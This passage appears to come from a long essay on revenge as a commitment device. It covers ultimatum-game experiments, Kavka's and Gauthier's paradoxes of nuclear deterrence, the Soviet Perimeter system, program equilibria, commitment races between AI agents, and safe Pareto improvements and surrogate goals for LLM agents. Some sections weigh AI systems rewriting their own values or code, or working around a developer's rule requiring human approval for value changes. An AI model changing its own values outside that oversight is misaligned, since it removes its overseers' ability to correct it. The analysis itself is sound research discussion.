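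People also give some weight to consequences. Several experiments, including one by Abbink and colleagues in 2004, found that responders refused unfair offers more often when they could change the proposer's later behaviour. People therefore seem to take revenge partly out of calculation and partly because they want it for its own sake.

### Do punishers end up ahead?

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested whether people gain by punishing. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could give up 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. The option to punish led people to cooperate more, but average earnings did not rise, and the people who earned the most tended not to punish. The correlation alone doesn't prove that punishing made people poorer, since a player whose partners keep defecting has more reason to punish and also earns less. But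 players could also respond to a defection by defecting, which put pressure on the other player without giving up a unit to punish.

Punishment can also provoke revenge. In a 2008 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis, group members contributed to a common fund and could then punish one another. Those who were punished could punish back, and they retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

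Neither experiment let people see each other's tempers before they first met, so punishers could benefit only from what their partners learned during play. In the models, avengers whose disposition is hidden also do badly. But counter-punishment adds a loss that the deterrence game omits, because that game ends once the defender has retaliated. If challengers strike back a quarter of the time and take another 4 from the defender, retaliating lowers his payoff by 4 on average instead of 3. Being known as vengeful then benefits him only if fewer than half of challengers cannot be deterred, compared with 57 per cent without counter-punishment. If challengers always strike back, the limit falls to about 36 per cent.

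## Nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed

A nuclear second strike is retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. It could kill millions of people who had no say in that attack, whereas refusing a low offer in a laboratory experiment costs a person a few euros. If the defender's own cities are gone, the strike may protect nobody. Yet a rival may hold back from attacking because it expects a second strike.

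Suppose peace is worth 100 to a country, an attack would leave it with 10, and retaliating would destroy what was left. Its rival has a 20 per cent chance of attacking if it expects no retaliation and a 2 per cent chance if it does. On average, the country ends up with 82 if it would not retaliate and 98 if it would. The intention to retaliate is therefore worth 16 before any attack, although acting on it would take the country from 10 to 0.

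### Kavka's three paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether it can be right to intend such retaliation. He describes a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens.
- Having this intention would very probably prevent the offence.
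- The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
- If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first condition holds only if a bluff would probably fail, for instance because spies would discover it. Kavka accepts that bluffing usually has a good chance of working, so few real situations meet this condition. The reasons in the fourth condition include the deaths of innocent civilians and the danger that fallout poses to the whole human race. Kavka's 1987 book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* adds ash and dust that would block the sun.

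He also needs the moral premise that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences. Many people reject this as a general rule, so he applies it only where doing otherwise would probably expose people to serious injustice, and where the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate meets both conditions, because it will probably prevent a catastrophe and the defender will probably never have to act on it.

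It follows that forming the intention is right, although acting on it would be wrong. This first paradox contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka replies that this belief is based only on the intended act, whereas an intention to retaliate also affects what the other side does. A defender can want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate.

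The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, because he knows he would have conclusive moral reasons not to. If he did not treat those reasons as conclusive, he would not be good, and if he treated them as conclusive but was still disposed to retaliate, he would not be rational. He can promise himself that he will retaliate, but a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act, and he only has reasons for having the intention.

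Some people can form the intention to retaliate, however. Kavka's example is a vengeful agent, who wants to punish grave wrongs no matter how much this harms others. In a special deterrent situation, where forming the intention is the right thing to do, such a person can do what a morally better person cannot.

The third paradox is that a good person may therefore be right to corrupt himself. A defender whom nobody expects to retaliate can hand the decision to someone known to want revenge, or to a machine. If he has neither, he can try to make himself vengeful, perhaps through re-education that changes his values. Even if bluffing is more likely to succeed, that is no reason not to try to change, since he can bluff in the meantime and keep bluffing if he fails. The same argument implies that a defender who is already vengeful would be wrong to reform.

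The philosopher Anthony Kenny accepts the principle that Kavka rejects and concludes that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, he also argues that nobody could rationally pursue any desirable goal by launching a nuclear war.

### Is it rational to carry out the threat?

David Gauthier's 1984 paper *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* is about what serves a person's aims, whether or not those aims are good. He argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out, because someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. On this view, a purely self-interested defender would retaliate even without a taste for revenge, because his earlier policy depended on his willingness to do so. Vengefulness would only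 give him an extra motive to do what was already rational.

Gauthier withdrew this defence ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), because he had come to see that threats differ from promises. Suppose a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely promising to help his neighbour a week later. Even after keeping his promise, he is better off than if he had never made it. But someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier therefore proposes that it is rational for someone to honour a commitment only if he still expects to do better than if he had never made it.

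A general policy of making threats can pass this test even when one threat fails. If a firm's policy of answering price cuts has prevented nine price wars that would each have cost it 1 million, it can lose 5 million fighting a tenth and still be ahead. But Gauthier thinks no policy can justify an "apocalyptic threat", which, if it failed, would require a person to bring utter disaster on herself. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained her, so a rational person cannot sincerely make such a threat.

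This conclusion applies best to a country that still has a lot to lose by retaliating. A country that an attack has already destroyed may have very little left to lose. If its policy had prevented earlier attacks, it might still be better off overall than it would have been without the policy, and Gauthier's revised test would then permit retaliation. The test is based on the agent's own aims, so harm to the other country's civilians counts only if the agent cares about them.

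Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argues that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, and that the first can be right even if the second is wrong. If deterrence fails, however, forming the intention may cause the wrongful retaliation.

Lewis considers the objection that giving oneself an intention to retaliate would require giving oneself a desire to retaliate, such as a desire for revenge. Retaliating would then seem rational because it would satisfy that desire. He replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with the rest of what the person wants. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh is more favourable, arguing that it can be rational to revise one's aims so that carrying out the threat serves them. In the deterrence game, the inner reward from retaliating is a revised aim of this kind.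 Whether it makes retaliation rational depends on whether one judges the act by that aim alone or by all the defender's aims.

Lewis holds that people who are ready to retaliate when it can do no good are vengeful, even if they became so for the best of reasons. He doesn't despise them for that, since he thinks a wish to avenge one's countrymen is inseparable from loyalty to them. But most of the victims of a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union would have been people who obeyed their government out of fear. He concludes that the retaliators would be protectors of their country who were also prepared to commit a massacre, and he sees no need to combine these two judgments into a single verdict.

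Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, similarly argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and that the resulting acts are still irrational. In an example he took from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so the robber can no longer get anything by threatening him. Under its influence, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

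Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they help to convince the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the example so that the robber already knows what the drug does and the mad acts achieve nothing. Only the man's state of mind protects him, and his acts are an unwelcome side effect. Similarly, a deterrent policy requires a disposition to retaliate, but gains nothing from retaliation after deterrence has failed.

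For Parfit, it might be rational for a country to make itself vengeful but irrational for it to take revenge. This seems more convincing than Gauthier's 1984 view, which gives the defender no reason to retaliate except that an earlier plan depended on his willingness to do so. Gauthier also argued that it is psychologically impossible to intend to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. That may be true of a defender who always does what he thinks rational. But a vengeful defender can want to retaliate without thinking it rational, so his threat can be credible whichever philosopher is right.

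### Threats that fail by accident

Parfit tests Gauthier's view with a threat made by mistake. Two men on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave, so the other trains himself to ignore all threats. Then, in a lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second man refuses because of his training, and they both die.

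Gauthier at first accepted that this refusal was rational, because the man had good reason to expect the disposition to benefit him. Gauthier later said that people need not keep a disposition that has made their lives worse. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. The disposition would still have benefited him on balance, so even on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die, whereas Parfit thinks he should hand it over.

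Nuclear retaliation raises the same difficulty if a technical fault or a disobedient officer launches the first missile. Under Gauthier's original account, a defender may reconsider if his circumstances are very different from those he planned for. But if he had foreseen accidents and decided to answer every attack anyway, he should retaliate. If he had instead made an exception for accidents, an attacker could pretend that a deliberate strike was a mistake.

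Useless retaliation after an accident is still wrong in Lewis's view and irrational in Parfit's. The risk of accidents also affects whether the defender should have formed the intention to retaliate, which Lewis notes may be too dangerous. In the earlier example, the intention was worth 16 to the defender. If retaliation would also do 100 of harm to the rival's people, a 2 per cent chance of it adds an expected harm of 2, which leaves a net benefit of 14. But a false alarm could also make the defender fire at a rival that had not attacked, and the rival might fire back. If each side would then lose 100, or 200 in total, the intention would do more harm than good if the chance of such a false alarm was above 7 per cent.

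A vengeful leader might not retaliate after an accidental launch, because vengefulness is a response to a wrong. In the ultimatum game, responders refused unfair offers less often when a computer had generated them than when a person had. But a leader whose cities had been hit might not believe that the launch was an accident, and might have only minutes to find out.

### Retaliation by machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn described the most extreme alternative to relying on a vengeful person, a hypothetical "doomsday machine" that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors would set off the machine if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

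Kahn used the doomsday machine to examine the idea that the best deterrent is the most frightening and certain one. The machine would be both, and unlike a vengeful leader, it could not decide against retaliating. But he thought it unacceptable because a single failure would kill everyone, and nobody could intervene to prevent it. Because the machine follows a punitive rule, it would also retaliate after an accident unless its designers had found a way for it to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks.

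A doomsday machine would also have to be public. A rival that doesn't know about the machine can't be deterred by it, so a secret machine would only make an attack more harmful. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove* (1964) depends on this problem, since the Soviet Union has not yet announced its doomsday machine when an American general sends his bombers.

The Soviet Union did build a system with some of these features, called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could activate the system in a crisis, giving a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker permission to act. If they lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the officers could launch command rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear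 missiles.

Much of this process was automatic, including the transmission of launch orders once the command rockets were in flight, but duty officers decided whether to launch those rockets. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, which the leadership rejected. Retaliation therefore depended on the choice of a few officers in a bunker, probably cut off from everyone they knew, so Perimeter was not a doomsday machine in Kahn's sense.

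The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred an American government that didn't know about it. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, argued that it reduced the pressure to launch missiles on an uncertain warning. Leaders could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved correct and they were killed. The American analyst Bruce Blair described the system publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

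Russian politicians have since used the system as a public threat. In July 2025, during a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev reminded him of the "Dead Hand". Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

Governments have also committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use them. An American defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. These commitments reduce the danger that a faulty machine will start a war. They also mean an attacker has to consider whether the people in control would retaliate.

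### Is revenge what makes nuclear threats credible?

The political scientists Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argue in *"Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It"* (2017) that leaders would retaliate after deterrence had failed, because humans have an evolved desire for revenge. A leader whose country had been destroyed would want to strike back even if it achieved nothing. Potential attackers expect this because they have the same psychology. On this account, nuclear deterrence works because people are less coolly rational than strategic theory often assumes.

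Anger could plausibly lead a leader to retaliate after deterrence has failed, but the evidence for this comes mostly from situations very unlike a nuclear war. Someone who refuses an unfair offer harms the person who made it, whereas nuclear retaliation would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with the attack. Retaliation also requires many people to carry out orders, and any of them might feel horror or despair rather than anger.

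Lewis had already given reasons to doubt that nuclear deterrence needs revenge. He argues that nobody could know after an attack that retaliation would serve no purpose except revenge. A president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of his country would survive or whether the enemy had done its worst. A counterattack might destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired, or stop the war before everything was lost. Leaders could therefore intend to retaliate only where it might do some good, and Lewis thinks this threat is frightening enough to deter an attack.

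Kenny, in a 1965 essay, and later Kavka, in discussion with Lewis, suggested that a threat of pure revenge must still lie in the background to deter an all-out attack on cities. Lewis answered that the victims of such an attack could not tell that it was all-out. His answer is less convincing for a submarine crew that survives for weeks and can find out what has happened at home, or for a country with only a few missiles, which might be unable to hit anything but cities.

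Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The public knows that the letters exist, but only the prime minister knows what they say. As long as the contents stay secret, an order not to retaliate would deter an attack as well as an order to retaliate.

Such uncertainty can deter an attack because nuclear retaliation is so destructive. If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as he would gain by attacking unopposed, a chance of retaliation above 1 in 100 is enough to deter him. A widespread suspicion that leaders might want revenge could therefore deter an attack even if most leaders would not retaliate.

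## Programs that read each other's code

If an attacker could read the prime minister's letters aboard British submarines and knew the commanders would obey them, an order to retaliate would deter him even if the prime minister had no wish for revenge. Computer programs can be open in this way because one program can read another's code before acting.

In a program game, each player hands in a program without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the other's code and picks an action. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs for which neither player could do better by handing in a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restate his definition and his main example, which is short enough to write out:

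```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    punish
```

In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is to defect. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The program is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

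Defecting against a program that isn't a copy is also in the punisher's own interest in the prisoner's dilemma, but standing firm against one in Chicken may not be. If both players use a program that yields to its copies and stands firm against all other programs, they get 2 each. If one player switches to a program that always stands firm, both get −1, though the copy-checking program could have got 0 by yielding. Like revenge, this punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, but it requires no motive beyond the instruction in the code.

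Checking for copies is a crude test, because one extra space makes two programs different. Duclaux and colleagues describe a more flexible program that cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues (2022) showed that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though the reasoning looks circular. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another solution, in which each program simulates the other. To avoid simulating each other forever, each cooperates outright with a small probability. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

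Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a general result about such commitments, the commitment folk theorem, which Clifton summarises in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. If players can make their commitments depend on each other's and can use a shared random device, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each player more than he could guarantee himself alone. Each program plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other does too, and otherwise holds the other player to his guaranteed minimum. The preferences that Herold and Kuzmics study, which depend on the opponent's type, support a similarly wide range of outcomes.

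In the deterrence game, the challenger can guarantee itself 0 by staying away, and the defender can guarantee itself 0 by giving way, so any division of the prize can be an equilibrium. The defender might keep all 4 or lose all 4, or a coin toss might decide who gets the prize. The theorem therefore shows only that deterrence is possible when programs can read each other's code.

### Punishment without a wish for revenge

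Suppose the defender's program retaliates if the challenger seizes the prize, and the challenger's program stays away from any defender whose code would retaliate. The challenger then stays away, and the defender keeps 4. If the defender submitted a program that gave way, the challenger would seize the prize and the defender would get 0. If the challenger submitted a program that always seized the prize, the challenger would get −2 instead of 0. Neither player gains by switching programs, even though the defender has no taste for revenge.

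Backward induction ruled out this outcome in the original game because the defender could reconsider once the prize was gone. In a program game, the defender cannot reconsider because its program runs as written. The challenger only has to be sure that the code it read is the code that will run. Agents that read each other's written principles face the same problem, and prose is also open to interpretation.

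A punitive rule can also avoid some of the losses that a taste for revenge brings. Whoever writes the rule can exempt accidents and limit the harm to what deterrence requires. In the deterrence game, the challenger only has to lose slightly more than the 4 it gains to be deterred, whereas a vengeful defender inflicts as much harm as it wants.

A defender's rule for retaliating can depend on whether the challenger has read it. When challengers recognise a rare avenger only 30 per cent of the time and one in ten cannot be deterred, the avenger's average payoff is about −1.1, because it fights everyone who failed to recognise it. A defender that retaliates only against challengers who have read its code averages about 1. But challengers who heard of this exemption would avoid reading the code, so the rule would have to cover everyone who had a chance to read it.

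A taste for revenge is worth less to an agent when others can read and trust its code, because a rule in that code provides the same protection.

### When a taste does better than a rule

A challenger that can read a program's rules can see which acts they don't cover. If a list of forbidden acts covers nine of the ten ways to take the prize, the challenger can use the tenth. A vengeful defender would resent the loss whichever way the challenger used. The rule's author could instead tell the program to retaliate against any deliberate taking of its property, but the program would then need to judge what was deliberate and what was its property. A rule becomes more like a disposition as it becomes more general.

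*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) examines a similar trade-off. It starts from Possajennikov's result about visible spite and altruism. In the two-firm example, spite benefited a firm because its rival responded by cutting output, but the rival could instead ignore the spite and keep its output fixed.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add agents that always take the same action, whatever they learn about the other player. If the rival always makes 4 units, a firm with Possajennikov's stable level of spite makes about 4.7 units and earns 15.6, less than the 16 it would have earned by making 4. The same spite would have earned it 17.3 against a self-interested rival that adjusts its output.

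They prove that, once fixed actions are possible, selection no longer singles out spite or altruism. In a population of spiteful firms, it is still true that no newcomer earns more than the existing firms. But a firm that always makes 4.5 units earns 13.5, the same as the spiteful firms, so such firms can become common by chance. A newcomer also can't earn more than the existing firms in a population where every firm always makes 4 units.

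DiGiovanni and colleagues then add a penalty for complexity. They subtract a small amount from the payoff of any agent that works out a best reply to each opponent, because this takes more thought than repeating one action. In a single game, even the smallest penalty rules out spite as a stable outcome, because a firm that always makes 4.5 units avoids it. But if every firm did that, a firm could raise its payoff from 13.5 to about 14.1 by making 3.75 units instead. The only stable population left is one in which every firm always makes 4 units.

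Playing many different games adds another kind of complexity, because an agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game. An agent with a preference can apply it to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two games with different incentives. They penalized agents for each separate action or preference they had to store, and for working out best replies.

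When the penalty for each stored item was high enough, the simulated populations nearly always settled on a preference, which was spite if the games rewarded hostility strongly enough and altruism if they rewarded friendliness. In one set of runs, one game strongly rewarded hostility and the other weakly rewarded friendliness. Agents became almost as spiteful when the first game made up a tenth of their encounters as when it made up most of them.

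The charge for a stored item had to be 100 to 200 times the charge for working out best replies, which DiGiovanni and colleagues concede may seem unrealistic. It was still small compared with what the agents could earn. When one game rewarded hostility as strongly as the other rewarded friendliness, a charge of 0.0015 was enough for every mixture of the two games. That is less than 1 per cent of the 0.16 that self-interested players earn in the poorer game.

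The secret handshake also works less well if complexity lowers payoffs, because mutants who use it need two ways of behaving and a way to choose between them. If their payoff falls enough, they cannot invade, and a wasteful preference can last.

These results support a general taste over a list of rules, but they do not directly support revenge. The model's preferences are fixed amounts of goodwill or ill will, each described by a single number, whereas revenge also requires an agent to recognise a wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues similarly argue that strategies that punish both wrongdoers and those who fail to punish them need a sophisticated understanding of what counts as a wrong in each game. Simpler strategies might displace them. A vengeful taste should therefore have the advantage where wrongs take many forms but are easy to recognise.

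### Would an agent delete its own threat?

A threat must also survive the agent's chance to rewrite its own code. Suppose a self-interested defender has a rule to retaliate, and a challenger seizes the prize anyway. If the defender can delete the rule before it takes effect, it will, because it gets 0 by deleting the rule and −3 by retaliating. A challenger that expects this isn't deterred.

A vengeful defender that gets an inner reward of 4 from retaliating would not delete its taste for revenge. After the loss of 3, retaliation is worth 1 to it and giving way is worth 0, so becoming meek would be a mistake by its current preferences. This makes the taste stable after an attack in a way that the rule is not.

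This protection is weaker before an attack. The defender probably wants things besides revenge, so it might agree to become meek in return for payment, or because it expected to meet many challengers who could not be deterred. If hardware or an outside party prevents changes to the code, a rule requiring retaliation is as durable as a taste for revenge. A challenger may also find the rule easier to check. Clifton asks how hard it would be for an agent to prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, even if its goals were written explicitly.

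The difference between a taste for revenge and a rule of retaliating is even smaller for an agent that can choose its own preferences. In its research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk counts changing one's own values as a form of commitment. A self-interested agent could give itself a taste for revenge for the same reason it would otherwise adopt a rule, much as Kavka's defender tries to corrupt himself.

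### Becoming impossible to deter

The share of undeterrable challengers was fixed in earlier calculations. But if agents can see each other's dispositions and change their own, a challenger might choose to become undeterrable.

Suppose a challenger gets an inner reward of more than 2 from defying a threat. Seizing the prize from an avenger is then worth more than 0 to it, although its material payoff is still −2. It therefore seizes the prize, as everyone can predict. The avenger gets −3, while a meek defender would get 0.

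A defender can avoid this loss if it is programmed to retaliate only against challengers that the threat could have deterred. It keeps the prize when it faces those challengers and gives way to the rest. If one challenger in ten is undeterrable, this defender averages 3.6, compared with 3.3 for a defender that retaliates against everyone. If six in ten are undeterrable, it averages 1.6, compared with −0.2.

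But the exemption rewards challengers for becoming undeterrable. The table shows material payoffs, with the challenger's first.

| | Defender retaliates against everyone | Defender spares the undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger can be deterred | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Challenger cannot be deterred | −2 and −3 | 4 and 0 |

If more than a third of defenders spare undeterrable challengers, those challengers earn more on average than ones that stay away, so their type spreads. Each defender gains by sparing them, but if enough defenders do so, they all eventually lose their prizes. Defenders as a group would do better if none of them could tell the two kinds of challenger apart, or if none cared about the difference. A vengeful defender does not care, because it wants to punish a wrong whether or not the threat could have prevented it.

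### Commitment races

The table also shows why the order of commitments matters. If the challenger is visibly undeterrable when the defender writes its code, the defender does best to spare it. If the defender has already bound itself to retaliate against everyone, and the challenger can see this, the challenger does best to remain deterrable. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first and have the other adapt, which researchers call a commitment race. If both bind themselves before seeing what the other has done, they get −2 and −3.

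Being able to read the other's code doesn't prevent this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. If both assistants choose the first slot, the first owner gets 3 and the second gets 1. Agreeing on the second slot reverses these payoffs, and agreeing on the third gives each owner 1. If the assistants choose different slots, neither owner gets anything.

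The second assistant's program could insist on the second slot unless the other program always chooses the first. This avoids a clash with a stubborn opponent but also rewards stubbornness. If the first owner's program always insists, he gets 3 against this program and 0 against a stubborn one. If it always gives way, he gets 1 for certain. Insisting is therefore better if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that his opponent's program will back down. The second owner may reason in the same way, in which case both hand in stubborn programs and get 0.

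Each program could read the other's code perfectly. But a program that always insists ignores what it reads, and its owner chose it without knowing what the other program would be. The programs' ability to read each other does not determine which program an owner should choose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the total is 120 per cent. Each could promise to withdraw a demand that proved incompatible with the other's, but an opponent that could read this promise would demand more, so each has a reason to make its demand irrevocable.

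Clifton concludes that better ways to make commitments and disclose information will not eliminate this kind of conflict, because agents sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others will do. More credible commitments could even increase the damage by encouraging more threats. He also notes that two agents who would rather punish each other indefinitely than accept a compromise behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

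A vengeful agent has in effect already committed itself, which gives it an advantage over anyone still deciding. But it may be unable to withdraw that commitment when it meets another agent like itself, which is a serious objection to vengefulness as a commitment device.

### Making failed threats less destructive

Agents that cannot agree on who should give way might still agree to limit the damage if neither does. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in 2022. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. For example, two sides could negotiate as they otherwise would but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

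In the deterrence game, the two sides could agree that whenever the defender would have retaliated, the challenger will instead return the prize and destroy 2 units of its own wealth. The challenger still ends up with −2, so the threat deters it as much as before. The defender gets 4 instead of −3.

The challenger must be able to verify that the defender would have retaliated without the agreement, which is difficult. Enforcing the agreement gains the defender 4, whereas real retaliation lowers its payoff by 3, so a meek defender has reason to pretend that it would have retaliated. A challenger who could have taken such a defender's prize unopposed would be worse off under the agreement. Readable code may make verification possible, but the Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the assumptions that need further study.

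A strong enough taste for revenge can also prevent such an agreement. A defender with an inner reward above 7 values retaliation at more than 4, so it would rather fight than get the prize back. Clifton argues more generally that spite narrows the range of settlements an agent prefers to conflict. A defender that retaliates because it follows a rule does not have this reason to refuse an agreement.

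DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that renegotiate. Each contains a default program for how it would bargain without renegotiation. Two such programs first work out what their defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, two stubborn programs could agree to replace any clash with the third slot, which gives both owners 1 instead of 0.

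An owner loses nothing by using such a program if others treat it no worse than they would have treated its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that owners are certain of this. The programs must still agree on which improvement to make, which could restart the original dispute. Under further assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will accept terms that give each at least the payoff from their least favourite efficient outcome.

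This guarantee could undermine deterrence. In the deterrence game, the challenger's least favourite efficient outcome is staying away and getting 0. If a failed attempt to seize the prize also left it with 0, it would have nothing to lose by trying, and would have a reason to try if there were any chance that the defender was meek. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises a related danger, that agents will demand more because they expect the agreement to limit the damage. It suggests requiring agents to make the same demands as they would if the other side had not joined the agreement, but it has not settled on the exact condition.

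### Changing the game without changing the bargaining

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by keeping the incentives of the original game. In their method, players first commit to actions that depend on the result of a "token game", then make their moves in that game, for example by writing them on paper. One example is a version of Chicken, shown in the table with the first player's payoff listed first.

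| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each payoff v in the original game becomes v/2 + 2.5 in the token game, so the players' incentives have the same structure. A player who would have dared in the original should also dare in the token game. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the matching outcome in the original, and better for at least one, so they don't need to agree on who would have swerved.

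The extra payoffs come from conceding, a move in the original game that the second player would never normally choose. It gives him 0 and the first player 8, and a payment between them can then produce the payoffs in the table. If both dare in the token game, they actually collide with a probability of about 42 per cent, and otherwise both swerve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that when players can destroy their own wealth but not pay each other, no token game of this kind exists if the players might already reach either of two different efficient outcomes. Neither outcome can improve for one player without getting worse for the other, so the formula must leave both unchanged, and a formula that leaves two outcomes unchanged leaves every outcome unchanged. The theorem applies to the deterrence game, because it is efficient for the defender to keep the prize and also efficient for the challenger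 to take it unopposed. The agreement to return the prize and destroy 2 units avoids this limit only by changing the defender's incentives, which is why the challenger must verify what the defender would have done.

Payments between players make more improvements possible, and so do bets with outsiders, in which the players sell an outside party a security whose value depends on the result of the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such bets work in almost any game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. The bets require an outsider who will honour the contract and cannot be tempted to interfere, much as Schelling's house buyer needed a third party whom the seller could not bribe. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments with randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments, produced more and larger improvements than earlier methods.

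### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes what the target of a threat cares about. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob uses an AI agent to make his decisions, and he can make it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

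For this to work, the new threat must be no more burdensome for Alice than the old one, and the agent must give in to both equally often. Alice must also believe that the agent will do so. If she is indifferent between the two threats, she might still choose the harmful one, so Bob could make his agent slightly more willing to give in to the harmless one. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has less reason to resist it.

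But this assumes that Alice makes threats to gain something. If she wants revenge, burning her own money gives her no satisfaction, because Bob doesn't suffer. A surrogate goal can therefore protect Bob from a calculating extortionist more easily than from an avenger.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Simply instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning it on example responses worked much better, as did a procedure with three separate steps: the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and responded to the translation without seeing the original.

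The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where someone might burn money but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuned models.

These results are encouraging but narrow. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. The researchers also had to adjust the instructions because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones. The experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe that the agent had a surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

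The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. It plans to test whether they recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out such agreements later. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent that no longer suffers when a threat is carried out could make riskier demands.

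Developers could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against the system acquiring harmful goals. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

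## AI agents that trade after reading each other's principles

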